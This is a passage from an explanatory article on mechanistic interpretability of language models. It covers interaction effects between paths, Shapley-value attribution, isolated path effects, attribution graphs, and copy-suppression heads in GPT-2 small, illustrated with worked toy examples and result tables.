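The simplest response is to choose one background and report the effect in it. For nonlinear systems, Pearl advises choosing the values that represent the policy under analysis. If we plan to cut path c in a model that otherwise runs normally, m will be active, so the relevant effect is −1. If we plan to remove m first, the relevant effect is +2. Most uses of interpretability involve changing a model in normal operation, so the clean background is usually the better choice.

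But measuring against a single background can miss whole groups of heads. In GPT-2 small, ranking by PIE puts only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while ranking by NIE puts all nine there. However, NIE ranks several heads that copy names lower than PIE does, including 9.9 and some of the backup heads.

Researchers could try to avoid the choice by using a reference prompt so similar to the clean one that the two backgrounds nearly match. But when the names are merely swapped, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 by NIE, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the reference has three unrelated names. The interaction shrinks partly because a name repeats in both prompts, so the experiment no longer tests much of what these heads contribute.

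### Averaging over backgrounds

Another response is to average over backgrounds using Shapley values, which come from game theory. A path's Shapley value is the average change in the metric when we activate that path, taken over every possible order of activating the paths one at a time.

Two paths can join in two orders, and each path's value is its average effect over both. Path c adds 2 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so its value is +0.5. Path m subtracts 3 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its value is −4.5. The values add up to the net effect of −4 because the method divides the interaction of −3 equally between the two paths.

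*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies this to a head's queries, keys and values. Each of the three can come from the clean or the reference prompt, so there are eight combinations to run. The three shares add up to the head's total importance. In the earlier attention example, the query path would get 1.2 and the value path 1.0.

The number of combinations grows quickly, however. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) assigns Shapley values to the attention heads of multilingual models by switching heads on and off. An exact calculation for GPT-2 small's 144 heads would need about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Researchers therefore take samples. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024), they ignore backgrounds in which fewer than half of the heads remain, and stop sampling a head once they are confident that its average is positive or negative. (Gradient-based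 methods offer cheaper ways to divide an effect into shares.)

Shapley values are useful when we need shares that add up, for instance to divide credit among many components, but they are less useful for deciding whether a path helps. Path c has a value of +0.5, the same as a path that always adds 0.5, even though c doesn't add 0.5 in any background. The value also has the wrong sign for predicting what happens if we cut c in a normal run. The sampling rule makes this worse because it stops sampling once the sign of the average is clear, even if the sign of the effect varies between backgrounds.

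### Reporting the interaction

The remaining option is to report the interaction alongside the separate effects. For c and m, this means giving +2, −3 and −3, which lets a reader work out the effect of either path in either background. For a whole component, it means giving both PIE and NIE, which takes only one more patched run per component for each pair of prompts.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that such interactions can be informative in their own right. One of their examples is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can eventually lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. By contrast, radiation damage to the gonads is permanent and causes infertility even after the exposure ends. Both causes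 act entirely through the damage, but only the reflux has to continue for the damage to lead to disease. A doctor can therefore infer from the interaction that removing the cause can still help after the damage has begun.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of networks. In the IOI circuit, the interaction is negative for all three name movers and positive for the heads that detect repeats, so its sign separates heads that can act alone from heads that depend on others. Interaction also explains why scores for single components don't predict what happens when we ablate several. In the date task, ablating one early MLP of GPT-2 small lowers the metric by 0.374, ablating the next lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The last drop is 0.216 larger than the sum of the first two. That difference is the interaction between the two MLPs, and it suggests that they partly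 do the same job.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort a circuit's edges into types by searching for important edges twice, once by patching out and once by patching in. Edges found only in the first search belong to AND gates, edges found only in the second belong to OR gates, and edges found in both are additive. They checked this on GPT-2 small, where removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one edge of an OR gate did little. In the IOI task, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions and OR gates joined heads with the same function.

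This sorting would misclassify path c. Chen and colleagues measure damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no sign, and none of their three types covers an edge that helps in one background and hurts in another. Path c has an effect of size 2 when we patch it in and size 1 when we patch it out. If both sizes exceed the threshold, c counts as additive, even though its interaction with m is larger than either effect.

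Reporting one interaction is also not enough when there are three or more paths. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point with an output that is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The interaction between the first two inputs is −2 when the third is 0 and +2 when the third is 1. The average is zero, so a single score for the pair could suggest that the two inputs don't interact.

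The same example shows why measuring a path in two backgrounds may not be enough. Switching on the first input raises the output by 1 when the other two are both off and when they are both on, so PIE and NIE would agree and INT would be zero. But if exactly one of the others is on, switching on the first input lowers the output by 1. A researcher who has already ablated part of a model is working in this kind of mixed background.

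To find out how much mixed backgrounds matter in practice, Aghilar and colleagues took ten heads from the IOI circuit and ran GPT-2 small with every combination of them mean-ablated, 1,024 in all. This gives the effect of each head in 512 backgrounds. The table shows the lowest and highest effect of each head on the logit difference:

| Head | Role | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | +0.19 |
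| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | +0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | +0.78 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.04 | +0.44 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | +0.16 | +1.12 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.22 | +1.51 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | +0.14 | +0.65 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | +0.37 | +1.13 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +0.32 | +1.82 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | +0.27 | +1.27 |

The last six heads helped on average in every background, so for these prompts and this kind of ablation we can say they help without specifying which of the other nine were intact, but we can't say this of the name movers. A range depends only on the two most extreme of the 512 backgrounds and doesn't show how common they are. The lowest value for 4.11 is close enough to zero that it may be noise, but the lowest value for 9.6 stayed negative across five sets of prompts.

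## From single edges to whole paths

Most of the experiments so far changed one component or cut one edge. A path can run through several edges, and its effect can't always be worked out from theirs. Even if we have accurately measured that A strongly affects B and that B strongly affects the answer, A may not affect the answer through B.

### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes the point with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder, and he survived because he ducked. But his survival didn't depend on the boulder, since he would have been fine without it. Philosophers say that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, which means that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

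If we write 1 for survival and 0 for death, the case looks like this:

| | Hiker stays upright | Hiker ducks |
|---|---|---|
| No boulder | 1 | 1 |
| Boulder | 0 | 1 |

Compared with the state with no boulder, the boulder alone changes survival by −1 and ducking alone changes it by 0. The interaction is +1, so the boulder's net effect is 0. If we measure the edge from ducking to survival while the boulder is rolling, we correctly get +1, but this doesn't tell us the boulder's net effect.

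Even when the only path from A to C runs through B, A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Suppose that switching A on raises B from 3 to 5, and that C is 1 if B is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Zero-ablating B takes C from 1 to 0, so B affects C. But switching A on or off doesn't change C, because B stays above 2 either way.

Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee transitivity. First, for every value that B can take, some value of A must produce it. Second, every path from A to C must pass through B. The threshold example breaks the first condition, because A cannot bring B down to 0. The example of the hiker breaks the second, because the boulder can kill him by a path that doesn't involve ducking.

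Mueller thinks neither condition is likely to hold in a neural network. Many neurons influence B, so A alone rarely determines its value. If B is one of n neurons in the layer between A and C, there are n paths from A to C, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. For a single prompt, B's other inputs are fixed, so the first argument is weaker, but the second still applies. An entire residual stream vector could serve as a bottleneck, though it is too coarse to explain much.

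Unlike survival, effects in a network are a matter of degree, but Mueller argues that the same problem applies to their sizes. A can have a large effect on B, and B on the output, while A has only a tiny effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels B's contribution. In practice, researchers also keep only the edges whose effects exceed some threshold, so each edge is again treated as either present or absent.

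The objection does hold for a linear network, where multiplying the edges gives the effect along the path, as it did for the path from C through D. But even there, the product is not C's net effect, because it leaves out C's direct edge.

Mueller advises treating each edge in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins. Keeping only components that change the output can leave gaps. One published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, contained a feature that promotes the next number but nothing that feeds into that feature. A feature is a pattern in the activations that a separately trained network picks out, ideally one with a recognisable meaning. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the metric. The new search found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then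 increasing sequences. It also found features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample.

### Testing a whole path at once

When an edge is patched, the change spreads from the receiver along every path that leaves it, so patching an edge doesn't isolate a single path. In the earlier version of C and D, an MLP erases a quarter of what they contribute. Cutting the edge from C to D removes an effect of −3 that goes from D straight to the output and an effect of +0.75 that goes from D through the MLP. The edge's score is the sum of the two, −2.25, which is not the effect of either path.

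Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), pass a change along one path only. For a path from a to b to c to the output, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the input to each node: x_a, x_b and x_c.
2. Calculate the change in a's output. To remove the path, this is Δa = −f_a(x_a). To compare it with a reference prompt, it is Δa = f_a(x_a*) − f_a(x_a).
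3. Add Δa to b's recorded input and calculate how b's output changes: Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b).
4. Do the same for c: Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c).
5. Add Δc to the final state of the residual stream and calculate the new logits.

Any influence that a has on c through other paths stays at its clean value. Apart from the sign, the version with a reference prompt gives the path-specific effect that Avin and colleagues defined, where the blocked edges keep their values from the clean run.

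On the IOI task, the circuits that this method found in GPT-2 small contained 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered it in a public benchmark, which scores a circuit by how much of the model's performance it keeps (higher is better) and how far its behaviour is from the model's (lower is better). These are some of the results for IOI:

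| Method | GPT-2 small: performance | GPT-2 small: distance | Qwen-2.5: performance | Qwen-2.5: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Patching single edges | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Removing whole paths | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Whole paths with a reference prompt | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Scoring whole paths worked about as well as scoring single edges in GPT-2 small and much worse in Qwen-2.5, where Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges. But the benchmark is a poor test of path scoring because it scores edges. Brunello and colleagues had to give each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that use it, so the scores of a path that helps and a path that hurts can cancel on an edge they share.

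The search has a similar weakness. It works backwards from the output and extends a partial path only if its score reaches a threshold. This assumes that no complete path contributes more than the partial path it extends, which can be false when paths oppose each other. If two paths that contribute +5 and −5 share their last edges, the shared part may score close to zero, and the search would then drop both paths. The rule as printed also keeps only scores above the threshold, so with a signed score it would discard every path that hurts.

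Another response to Mueller splits up the network's nonlinear parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, rewrite an MLP that receives attention output a and the earlier stream x as

mlp(a + x) = mlp(a) + mlp(x) + compensation

The compensation term is the remainder that makes the equation exact, and it contains the interaction between the two inputs. The paper traces paths only through the separate responses, so the interaction belongs to no path. Removing the paths linked to a skill (between 325 and 622) destroyed almost all of GPT-2 small's original predictions on prompts that needed the skill. Removing 500 random paths did far less damage. However, the paper scores a path by how often it appears in the circuits for different prompts, which doesn't show whether the path helps or hurts.

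### Shares that add up

When paths interact, the effects of cutting them one at a time don't add up to the net effect. Liu, Faragalla and colleagues avoid this in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* by dividing the whole change in the output among the paths. The derivation needs only basic calculus:

1. Move the input in a straight line from the reference x* to the clean input x, so that x(t) = x* + t(x − x*), with t going from 0 to 1.
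2. The total change in the metric y is the sum of the tiny changes along the way: Δy = ∫ (dy/dt) dt.
3. At each point on the line, the chain rule splits dy/dt into one term for each path from the input to the output. The term is the product of the derivatives along the path's edges, times the rate at which the input is moving.
4. Integrate each term separately. The result is that path's share of Δy.

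For a path from input i through nodes n₁, n₂ and so on to the last node n_k, this gives:

share = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂n_k) · … · (∂n₂/∂n₁) · (∂n₁/∂x_i) · (x_i − x_i*) dt

Each derivative is the change in the receiving node per unit change in the sending node, with the receiver's other inputs held fixed. For C and D the derivatives are constant, so the shares are 2 and 1.5 × (−2) = −3, the same as the effects of cutting the paths.

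The shares add up to Δy because the terms in step 3 add up to dy/dt at every point. If we sort the paths into groups, the group totals also add up to Δy, as long as each path belongs to exactly one group. A neuron's contribution is the sum of the shares of all paths through it, and an input pixel's is the sum over all paths that start there. In a network where every path crosses each layer once, the contributions of the neurons in any one layer therefore add up to Δy. In a transformer, we also have to include the paths that skip a layer's heads through the residual stream. If we added up the contributions of heads in two different layers, we would double-count any path that passes through heads in both.

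A division can add up to C's net effect of −1 and still be wrong, since +7 and −8 also add up to −1. The shares have a causal meaning because each is a sum of small effects that we could in principle test by nudging the input and passing the change along one path.

### An earlier use: which verb agrees with which noun

As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already defined the same quantity in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They required the influences of the paths to add up to the influence of the input, and observed that the chain rule divides it this way.

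The model studied was an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. It had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "the boys behind the tree", and the metric was the score of "run" minus the score of "runs". Of the 6,946 paths from the subject to the metric in these sentences, the same one always had the largest positive share. The strongest path from the other noun, "tree", runs through the same kinds of memory cells but pushes the metric towards the verb that agrees with "tree". It therefore helps when the two nouns are both singular or both plural, and hurts when they differ.

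Lu and colleagues tested this by disabling each path and measuring how often the model preferred the right verb:

| Subject / other noun | Intact model | Without the other noun's path | Without the subject's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular / singular | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Singular / plural | 74% | 94% | 36% |
| Plural / singular | 80% | 92% | 24% |
| Plural / plural | 97% | 91% | 66% |

Disabling the other noun's path improved accuracy by 20 and 12 percentage points in the two cases where the nouns differ in number. It reduced accuracy when both were plural, because the path had been supporting the right answer. Disabling the path meant fixing two internal values at their averages, which also affects other paths through the same points.

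Larger models have too many paths to list. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), Lu, Wang and colleagues therefore studied BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, by adding up the influence of all paths through a chosen sequence of nodes, then refining the sequence one node at a time. Skip connections, which carry the residual stream past the attention heads, made up 75.4% of the nodes on the paths they found. Their search always follows the node with the largest summed influence, so it can also miss strong paths whose influences cancel in the sum.

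### A network we can solve by hand

Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has two inputs, a and b:

c = a × b

d = a + b − c

Each input reaches d directly and through c. Take a reference of zero for both inputs, so that at point t on the line they are ta and tb. On a's direct edge the derivative is 1, and its share is a. On the path through c, the derivative of c with respect to a is tb, and the derivative of d with respect to c is −1. The share is therefore

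∫₀¹ (−1) · tb · a dt = −ab/2

Adding the two contributions gives a − ab/2, which is zero whenever b is 2. For example, if a is 1 and b is 2, the direct path contributes +1 and the path through c contributes −1, so if we added up the paths through a, we would conclude that a contributes nothing.

Removing a can still change d, even though a's share is zero. In the clean background, where b is 2, setting a to 0 raises d from 1 to 2, so a's net effect is −1. In the reference background, where b is 0, a's net effect is +1. In this example, a's share is the average of these two effects.

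For a = 1 and b = 2, we can compare the shares with the effects found by patching each path in the clean run or in the reference run:

| Path | Share | Patched out of the clean run | Patched into the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → d | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum | +1 | −1 | +3 |

The output changes by +1 in total, and only the shares add up to that. Patching out counts the product ab twice, because cutting either path through c removes all of it. Patching in never counts it, because the product stays at zero until both paths are active. The shares split the product equally between the two paths, as Shapley values would. Liu and colleagues note that the shares and Shapley values agree in this network but need not agree in general.

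If we wanted to know what happens when we cut the path from a through c, −2 would be the right prediction, not −1.

### A neuron with 16,384 paths

Liu and colleagues then looked for cancellation in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. It has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each and one output logit for each digit. They chose a neuron in the first hidden layer that is often active and tends to matter for the right answer, but whose activation is a poor guide to its contribution. A path from this neuron to a logit passes through one neuron in the second layer and one in the third, so there are 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to each logit.

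On images of a 3, the neuron is active but contributes almost nothing to the logit for 3. The shares show that its paths are strong but cancel. The positive and negative totals are nearly equal, and they are similar in size to the totals in cases where the neuron has a large net effect. The net effect is large and negative for the logit for 8, where the negative paths outweigh the positive ones, and large and positive for the logit for 9.

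The researchers chose this neuron because it looked unusual, so they also examined the whole layer. For each neuron, they divided the sum of the absolute shares by the absolute net contribution. (For C, this ratio is 5 / 1 = 5.) Across all first-layer neurons, digits and logits, the ratio was about three times as high when they split the contribution by complete paths as when they split it only by the neuron's outgoing edges. Networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same distribution. Some of this increase was inevitable, because splitting a sum into smaller parts can raise the ratio but never lower it, though this does not explain why the increase was so large.

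The choice of reference image can also change the signs. The main analysis used a black reference. With a grey, white or average reference, the pattern of cancellation stayed much the same, and so did the signs on most images. But on a few images, nearly every path changed sign. The neuron's activation on these images lay between its activations on the black reference and on the other reference, so it rose from one reference to the image and fell from the other.

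Liu and colleagues also avoid searches that can miss paths that cancel each other. Their search uses the absolute sizes of the derivatives to calculate an upper bound on how strong any single continuation of a partial path could be, so paths of opposite sign don't cancel in the bound. It found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer digit network in 11 minutes on a laptop. Language models are much harder to search, since storing the neuron-level derivatives between just one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes.

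The same kind of cancellation appears in a model of the mouse retina with 256 paths to each of 36 output cells. The paths' absolute shares add up to a median of 6.2 times the net output, and the strongest inhibitory paths pass through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones. This is better evidence about the model than about a real retina, since the median correlation between predicted and recorded activity was only 0.42. Cancellation also appears in an image transformer. Paths that pass through a head in each of two chosen layers often had a small net contribution made up of larger positive and negative parts, and patterns of these contributions changed sign between images of the same object.

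### Do the shares predict what patching finds?

Liu and colleagues compared the shares of the digit neuron's 100 strongest paths with their patching effects. They measured each path in 3,001 backgrounds, one with the rest of the network intact and 3,000 with a random selection of the other 127 first-layer neurons set to their reference values. Averaged over images of a 3, a path's share was close to its patching effect, and the gap was much smaller than the variation between many of the backgrounds. They also patched all the neuron's positive paths together, then all its negative paths, then all 16,384. For each digit and logit, each group's effect was close to the sum of its paths' shares.

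Patching all the positive paths at once changed the output by about the predicted amount. This is good evidence that the positive and negative totals reflect real effects in the network, and that their cancellation is not an artefact of the calculus.

Although the test of single paths used many backgrounds, they changed only other first-layer neurons and left the chosen neuron's own opposing paths intact. The results are also averages over images, so a path's share and the effect of cutting it may still disagree on any one image. The digit network also has no attention heads, which multiply their inputs much as c does. In the toy network, multiplication can make a path's share half the size of the effect of cutting it, so the two may differ more in a language model.

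### Signed edges between features

In language models, researchers often trace paths between features instead of neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. They then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, with nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the output logits and the transcoder's errors.

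An edge in this graph is the direct effect of one node on another, which can be positive or negative. It equals the sender's activation times the amount that each unit of that activation adds to the receiver's input. This calculation is exact because the method holds the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values on the prompt. With those fixed, an attention head moves information with constant weights. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) makes the same point about an earlier method of this kind, in which the connections between features are strictly linear for a given input.

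An attribution graph with signed edges can show that a feature supports an answer along one path and opposes it along another. But it leaves out every path that works by changing where a head attends. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by steering the name movers' attention away from "John". If we held the name movers' attention fixed, we would see them copy "Mary" but not what made them attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

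A missing path can also give the net effect the wrong sign. Suppose a feature at some token raises the token's value in a later head from 3 to 4, but also changes the token's key so that the head's attention to it falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Without the feature, the head writes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. With it, the head writes 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the feature's true effect is −0.4. An attribution graph holds the attention at 0.5, so it gives the effect as 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5.

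The duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit also help through the values of the S-inhibition heads and hurt through the keys. An analysis that holds attention fixed would include the helpful path and omit the harmful one.

Newer methods add some of what is missing. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of interactions between features and includes this information in attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now offers a version for Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention. For each node, it lists the features, and the pairs of query and key features, that contribute most to where the node attends.

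In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace signed paths through queries, keys and values without training a replacement network. On GPT-2 small, their method recovered the three connections between groups of heads that they looked for in the IOI circuit, including whether each works through queries, keys or values. The version that traces queries, keys and values together gives each a weight of one third by convention, so a path's score need not match the effect of cutting that path. The method also limits how far scores can grow when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so it may understate opposed paths when they are most evenly matched.

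Attribution graphs also omit features that are inactive on the prompt, although removing something else might activate them. Researchers can account for both omissions by testing a feature directly. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package on PyPI for building these graphs, lets them set a feature to any value and observe how the model's output changes. If they let the attention patterns and all later features recompute, the change in output is the feature's net effect, and they can check whether it has the same sign as the sum of the paths in the graph.

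## Heads that suppress the right answer: the path, the prompt or the measure?

In the IOI task, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of the right name. Yet on ordinary text, head 10.7 improves GPT-2 small's predictions on average. We might conclude that it helps along one path and hurts along another, but that is only one of four ways in which a component can seem to do both:

- It may help along one path and hurt along another.
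- It may help on some prompts and hurt on others.
- It may help against one background (the state of the rest of the model) and hurt against another.
- It may help by one metric and hurt by another.

Only the first claim depends on which path is considered, because the other three could be true of a component whose only path is its direct edge to the output.

We can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the effect changes sign:

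| Claim | What we change | What we keep |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The edges along which we patch the component's output | Prompts, background and metric |
| Prompt | The pair of prompts | Path, metric, and the rule for setting the background |
| Background | Which other components we ablate or patch | Prompts, path and metric |
| Metric | The number we calculate from the output | Everything else, including the runs themselves |

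The test for metrics takes the least work because it needs no new runs. The test for prompts requires the signed effect on each prompt, not only the average.

### Copy suppression, step by step

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They found that it mostly does one thing, which has three steps:

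1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. It writes directly to the output, lowering the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

These steps happen whether or not the predicted token is right. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The head does the same thing in the proverb, but here the copied word is the correct answer. The suppression usually isn't strong enough to change the model's top prediction.

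Part of the evidence comes from the weights. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how the logits would change if the head attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They then calculated which token in the whole vocabulary the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, it was the predicted token itself.

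They also looked at real text, concentrating on the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect. These accounted for half of its overall reduction in the loss (the model's prediction error, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token). In a sample of these completions, 80% met three conditions, one for each step:

- Just before the head, the model's ten most likely next tokens included one from earlier in the text.
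- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The first condition requires reading a prediction from the middle of the network. McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and multiplies the residual stream at that point by the unembedding matrix.

### How much of the head this explains

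To measure how much of 10.7's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and checked how much of its effect remained:

1. Split the head's output into the contributions from each earlier token.
2. Keep the contributions from the 5% of those tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at this point. Replace the others with their averages.
3. From each contribution that remains, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.
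4. Measure how far the model's predictions are from its normal ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Call the average over the text D_kept.
5. Do the same after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, to get D_removed.

explained share = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

The result was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% for the one percent of completions on which ablating the head changed the predictions most.

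The 76.9% is a share of the head's direct effect only, because step 5 removes nothing else. To justify this restriction, McDougall and colleagues ablated different sets of paths and found that most of the head's effect on the loss came through the direct path.

The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains also depends on the metric. It is 82% with the average change in loss instead of the KL divergence, but only 45% with the average absolute change, in which help and harm can't cancel. So copy suppression accounts well for the head's average benefit but less well for how much the head helps or hurts on individual tokens.

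The same filtering preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, although none scored as high as head 10.7. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head suppresses copies. The second step of the mechanism is less well understood than the third. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention to each token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token, they recovered 25% of the KL divergence. Taking related words into account (such as "prison" and "prisons") and fitting two extra numbers per token brought this to 61%. Something else in the residual stream, which they could not identify, also helps determine where the head attends.

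### Why a harmful head can reduce the average error

A head that lowers the right answer on IOI can still be useful if copied tokens are often wrong. Suppose the model tends to give a copied token a probability of 95%, but the token is right only 80% of the time. A suppressing head brings the probability down to 80%, and the rest goes to the token that is right when the copied one is wrong. These are the losses:

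| Copied token | How often | Loss without the head | Loss with the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 20% | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The head makes the prediction worse four times out of five but still reduces the average loss, because a confident wrong answer adds much more to the loss than a slightly underconfident right one.

IOI prompts belong in the first row. Wang and colleagues built them so that the name mover heads always copy the correct name. On these prompts, a head that suppresses that name can only look harmful, even if it would help on prompts where the copied name is wrong.

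The head's effect therefore differs between IOI and ordinary text because the prompts differ. The choice of metric doesn't explain the difference, since a head that lowered the logit of "Mary" and changed little else would also raise the loss on an IOI prompt. Paths with opposite effects aren't needed to explain it either, because the head's direct path alone could produce every number in the table.

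McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 hurts on almost as many OpenWebText completions as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers, not just the suppressing ones, have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Even the S-inhibition head 8.10, which clearly helps on IOI, has a harmful direct effect on most completions in ordinary text, although its average direct effect there is beneficial.

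The effect of head 10.7 varies within the IOI task too. Its mean across Vaidvanathan and colleagues' 1,000 pairs of prompts is −1.25, and their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, the head helps on about 9% of the pairs.

None of this explains why training produced such a head. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers let the model hedge, as in the example above. Consistent with this, McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7 spreads probability over more tokens and makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads do the opposite. But they point out that the reduced overconfidence could be a side effect of correcting other heads. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads might learn to copy them indiscriminately, and 10.7 might have formed to correct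 that. The weak suppression of function words fits both accounts, because seeing one is little help in predicting what comes next, and GPT-2 small tends to predict them less confidently.

A third possibility is that the head corrects GPT-2's tendency to predict the current token again. GPT-2 has this tendency because it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. However, copy suppression also occurs, more weakly, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

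### The same head without its helpers

The harm that 10.7 and 11.10 do on IOI also depends on the background. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured their effects on the logit difference by patching them out of the clean run, first with the rest of the model intact and then with one S-inhibition head ablated. For the middle three rows, the figures follow from adding their reported interactions to the intact effects:

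| Head ablated first | Effect of 10.7 | Effect of 11.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.25 | −0.83 |
| 7.3 | −1.08 | −0.72 |
| 7.9 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 8.10 | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| 8.6 | −0.62 | −0.41 |

Ablating 8.6 halves the harm from both heads. A likely reason is that S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 keep the name movers' attention on "Mary". Without 8.6, the name movers copy "Mary" less strongly, so the negative name movers have less to suppress.

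Ablating the three name movers themselves goes further and reverses the sign. The effect of 10.7 becomes +0.27, so the head now helps. Wang and colleagues saw a similar reversal in 2022 when they ablated the name movers and measured direct effects again. They compared the same path before and after, so their reversal comes from a change of background, not from one path helping and another hurting.

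Copy suppression explains most of this. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the negative name movers receive from the name movers with activations from a sentence about three unrelated people. Both heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and to the first "John", whereas they normally favour "Mary". This explains why the heads stop doing harm, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would help. They may help because "John" occurs twice, so a head that attends equally to each occurrence of a name could lower John's logit more than Mary's.

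A background could change a head's effect in two ways. The rest of the model might respond differently to the same vector, or the head might write a different vector because its own inputs have changed. Ablating the name movers changes the inputs to 10.7, so the second is possible here. We can check the first by inserting the vector that 10.7 writes on the clean prompt into the run on the reference sentence, where the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' figures for this insertion are −1.61 for 10.7 and −0.85 for 11.10. Both heads' clean outputs work against "Mary" in this background too, and 10.7's does so even more strongly.

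This suggests that 10.7 becomes helpful without the name movers mainly because its output changes. Ablating the name movers while holding 10.7 at its clean output would test this directly. The final sum is nearly linear, so 10.7's direct effect should stay negative.

Patching in and patching out both give negative effects for head 10.7, so neither would have revealed this reversal. The sign changes only after we ablate the name movers.

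Head 11.2, one of the backup name movers, behaves similarly. Its effect is −0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 after Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablate the name movers. This is also a change of background, so it doesn't show whether the head has opposed paths.

### Does any suppressing head have opposed paths?

On the IOI task, head 10.7 hurts the right answer both directly and overall in the clean run, but one of its paths could still help and be outweighed by the others.

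The most likely candidate is the path through head 11.10, which also suppresses copies. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, the model predicts that token less strongly, so 11.10 attends to it less and lowers its logit less. The path through 11.10 should therefore raise the logit that the direct path from 10.7 lowers.

McDougall and colleagues tested this path on ordinary text. They ablated all the indirect paths from 10.7, then did the same but left the connection to 11.10 intact. The loss rose about twice as much when they ablated every path, so this one connection could account for up to half of the head's indirect effect on the loss. To their surprise, leaving the connection intact made little difference to the KL divergence, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the result.

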